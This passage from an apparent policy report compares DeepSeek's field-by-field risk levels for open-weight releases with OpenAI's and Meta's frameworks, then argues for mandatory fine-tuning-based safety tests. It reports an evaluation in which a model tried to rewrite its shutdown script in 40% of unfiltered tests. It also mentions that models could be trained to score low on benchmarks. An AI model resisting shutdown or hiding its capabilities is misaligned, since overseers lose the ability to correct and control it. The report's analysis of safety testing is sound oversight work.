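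The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each field, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release bring the risk down to an acceptable level. It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with leading closed ones, and assigns a separate level for each field:

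| Level | The model's position in that field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary approval |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of "red lines", safeguards, a test without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
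| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that leaves an internally documented safety margin |

Setting the levels by field is sensible, because a model that is mediocre overall can still be the best available at one dangerous task. DeepSeek also asks its staff to record a release's marginal and cumulative contribution to the risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty. This helps prevent many small increases from adding up unnoticed.

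The red lines are risks that DeepSeek would not accept whatever other developers do, so they act as a check on the comparisons with competitors. But they rest mainly on expert judgment. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, points out that the company uses no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the margin at L3 has to be. A 5-point margin offers little protection if the test has an error of 11 points either way.

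### Does the policy require fine-tuning?

In its "no-guardrail" test, DeepSeek only switches off the safety filters of its online service. 赵 and 刘 report that every model meant for download must undergo this test, and 程 lists it among the conditions for L2. None of the three mentions a requirement to fine-tune the model, or even to suppress its refusals. As they describe it, the test covers only the released version.

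Testing without the provider's filters is still worthwhile. At DeepSeek's request, Concordia AI evaluated one of the company's models and published the results in November 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. A test through the online service would have missed most of these attempts.

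DeepSeek could also put a model at the wrong level if it tests models without fine-tuning them. In a hypothetical example, its new model scores 48 on a hazardous-biology test and the strongest open-weight rival scores 50, so the new model counts as L1 and needs no red-line analysis. After the same worst-case fine-tuning, the new model scores 62 and the rival 56. An attacker would then prefer the new model, so it should have been at least L2. Models can respond differently to the same training, and developers can't predict the ranking after fine-tuning from the ranking before it.

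For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. To show that a safeguard would still work, DeepSeek would have to try to remove it.

Most of the oversight is internal. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. Staff who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases, but the company that wants to release the model chooses the tests, sets the red lines and judges the result.

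### How OpenAI and Meta handle open weights

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is more explicit about fine-tuning. It requires evaluators to approximate what an attacker could get out of a model, using a version that hardly ever refuses and the best software available. They must also match the testing to the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI will release its weights. The gpt-oss study put this into practice. However, the framework sets no budget, and OpenAI's reviewers could not see the thresholds the company used to interpret the scores.

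Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a major cyberattack or a biological attack, and then identifies the abilities someone would need to cause them. Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped with such an outcome. Its most serious category is for models that would "uniquely enable" one, so a dangerous new model could fall outside that category if existing tools, such as a model that is already free to download, offer comparable help.

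A developer could combine the better parts of these policies by using DeepSeek's separate levels for each field and assigning them only after the fine-tuning that OpenAI's framework calls for.

### What developers disclose

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. The researchers argue that existing practices, designed largely for closed models, don't account for the risks specific to published weights, and they propose numbered approaches that do. Only one family fulfilled approaches 1 to 4, and most fulfilled none.

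One of the four researchers, Stephen Casper, also led the paper on open technical problems cited throughout this report, so the two works are not independent assessments of the field. The count is still striking, though it ends before Inkling's release.

An October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies (about 31 models) had published safety results, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The figure probably overstates the problem, because it covers several years and likely includes many models too weak to be dangerous. A count limited to each company's most capable model would be more informative.

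Developers may also run tests they don't publish. In September 2025 an anonymous source said that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*. But the model documentation for V3.2, which DeepSeek released that December, mentioned no such evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that outsiders couldn't know whether DeepSeek had tested it.

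DeepSeek now promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must confirm that the company assessed the model under its policy and name the risk fields covered. It must also summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. This would be a large improvement on the documentation for V3.2, but a summary can still leave out details that readers need, as Thinking Machines did when it gave its conclusion about the fine-tuned versions of Inkling without their scores or the budget.

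### The case for making tests mandatory

When testing is voluntary, the developer decides whether to test. It gets the benefits of a release, while other people bear most of the harm if the release goes wrong. A careful developer also loses time to competitors that skip the tests. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among developers subject to the same law.

A rough calculation suggests that a test could be worth its direct cost even if it only slightly lowered the chance of a disaster. In the earlier examples, 1,000 expert-written training examples cost $200,000 and 20 trial runs of reinforcement learning cost about $95,000. An assessment at this combined price of $295,000 would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster, the amount in California's definition of catastrophic risk, by about 1 in 3,400. This leaves out salaries and the cost of delaying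 a useful model. The test also has to influence the developer's decisions, since a bad result can prevent a disaster only if the developer acts on it.

Rules that require testing also need to specify which results would block a release. Otherwise, testing would produce better information but might not stop any releases. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and a society better able to withstand attacks.

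### Objections and replies

**Small developers may be unable to pay.** At the prices assumed earlier, the computing to train Inkling would have cost about $15 million, so a $295,000 assessment would add only 2%. The computing to train a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would cost about $8,000. Expert data for the assessment would cost about 24 times as much, and a university group would probably not publish the model.

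This argument is a good reason not to apply the same test to every model, but it doesn't do much to justify leaving the most capable models untested. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) treats how to balance managing risks with protecting innovation as a central problem for the EU's rules. A proportionate rule could start with a cheap screening test that includes some light fine-tuning, and require the full study only if the model came close to a capability threshold or to the strongest model already available. A public institute could also pay for the expert data once and let every developer use it under secure conditions.

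**Testing rules may favor closed models.** Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules penalizing open-weight models would favor closed ones and give other countries the lead in open models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that closed models can also suffer breaches and misuse, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells the processors that people use to run open models, but its point about relying on a few providers is reasonable.

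Requiring tests does not penalize openness if closed models face demanding tests too. The tests can differ because the risks differ. A closed provider should have to show that its monitoring works, while an open-weight developer should have to show what fine-tuning can do to its model. NVIDIA also argues, correctly, that openness lets many more people examine and strengthen models, but their work mostly begins after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw a dangerous model.

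**Developers may release their models from another country.** This objection is harder to answer. If one country requires tests and another doesn't, a developer can publish from the second, and people everywhere can download the weights. The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, which gives those with European customers a reason to comply. Developers with no business there have much less reason to, and no rule will stop an attacker from using a model once it is online.

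The rule would still affect developers that want large companies as customers, since those companies can refuse models that don't meet it. The direction of policy in China also weakens the claim that American or European rules would simply leave the market to developers that don't test. When DeepSeek adopted its policy, it insisted that it would remain an open-weight developer. Its next L2 or L3 model will show whether it is willing to delay or withhold the weights when its own tests give it a reason to.

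The tests may not be good enough to put into law. A statute that named a particular benchmark would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to score low on it. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring developers to assess the most dangerous version of the model that a specified kind of attacker could make. Developers would report the budget, methods, comparison models and scores to a regulator, which could keep dangerous details confidential and update the tests as methods improve. The regulator would need staff who can tell a serious fine-tuning study from a weak one, and enough computing power to repeat part of it.
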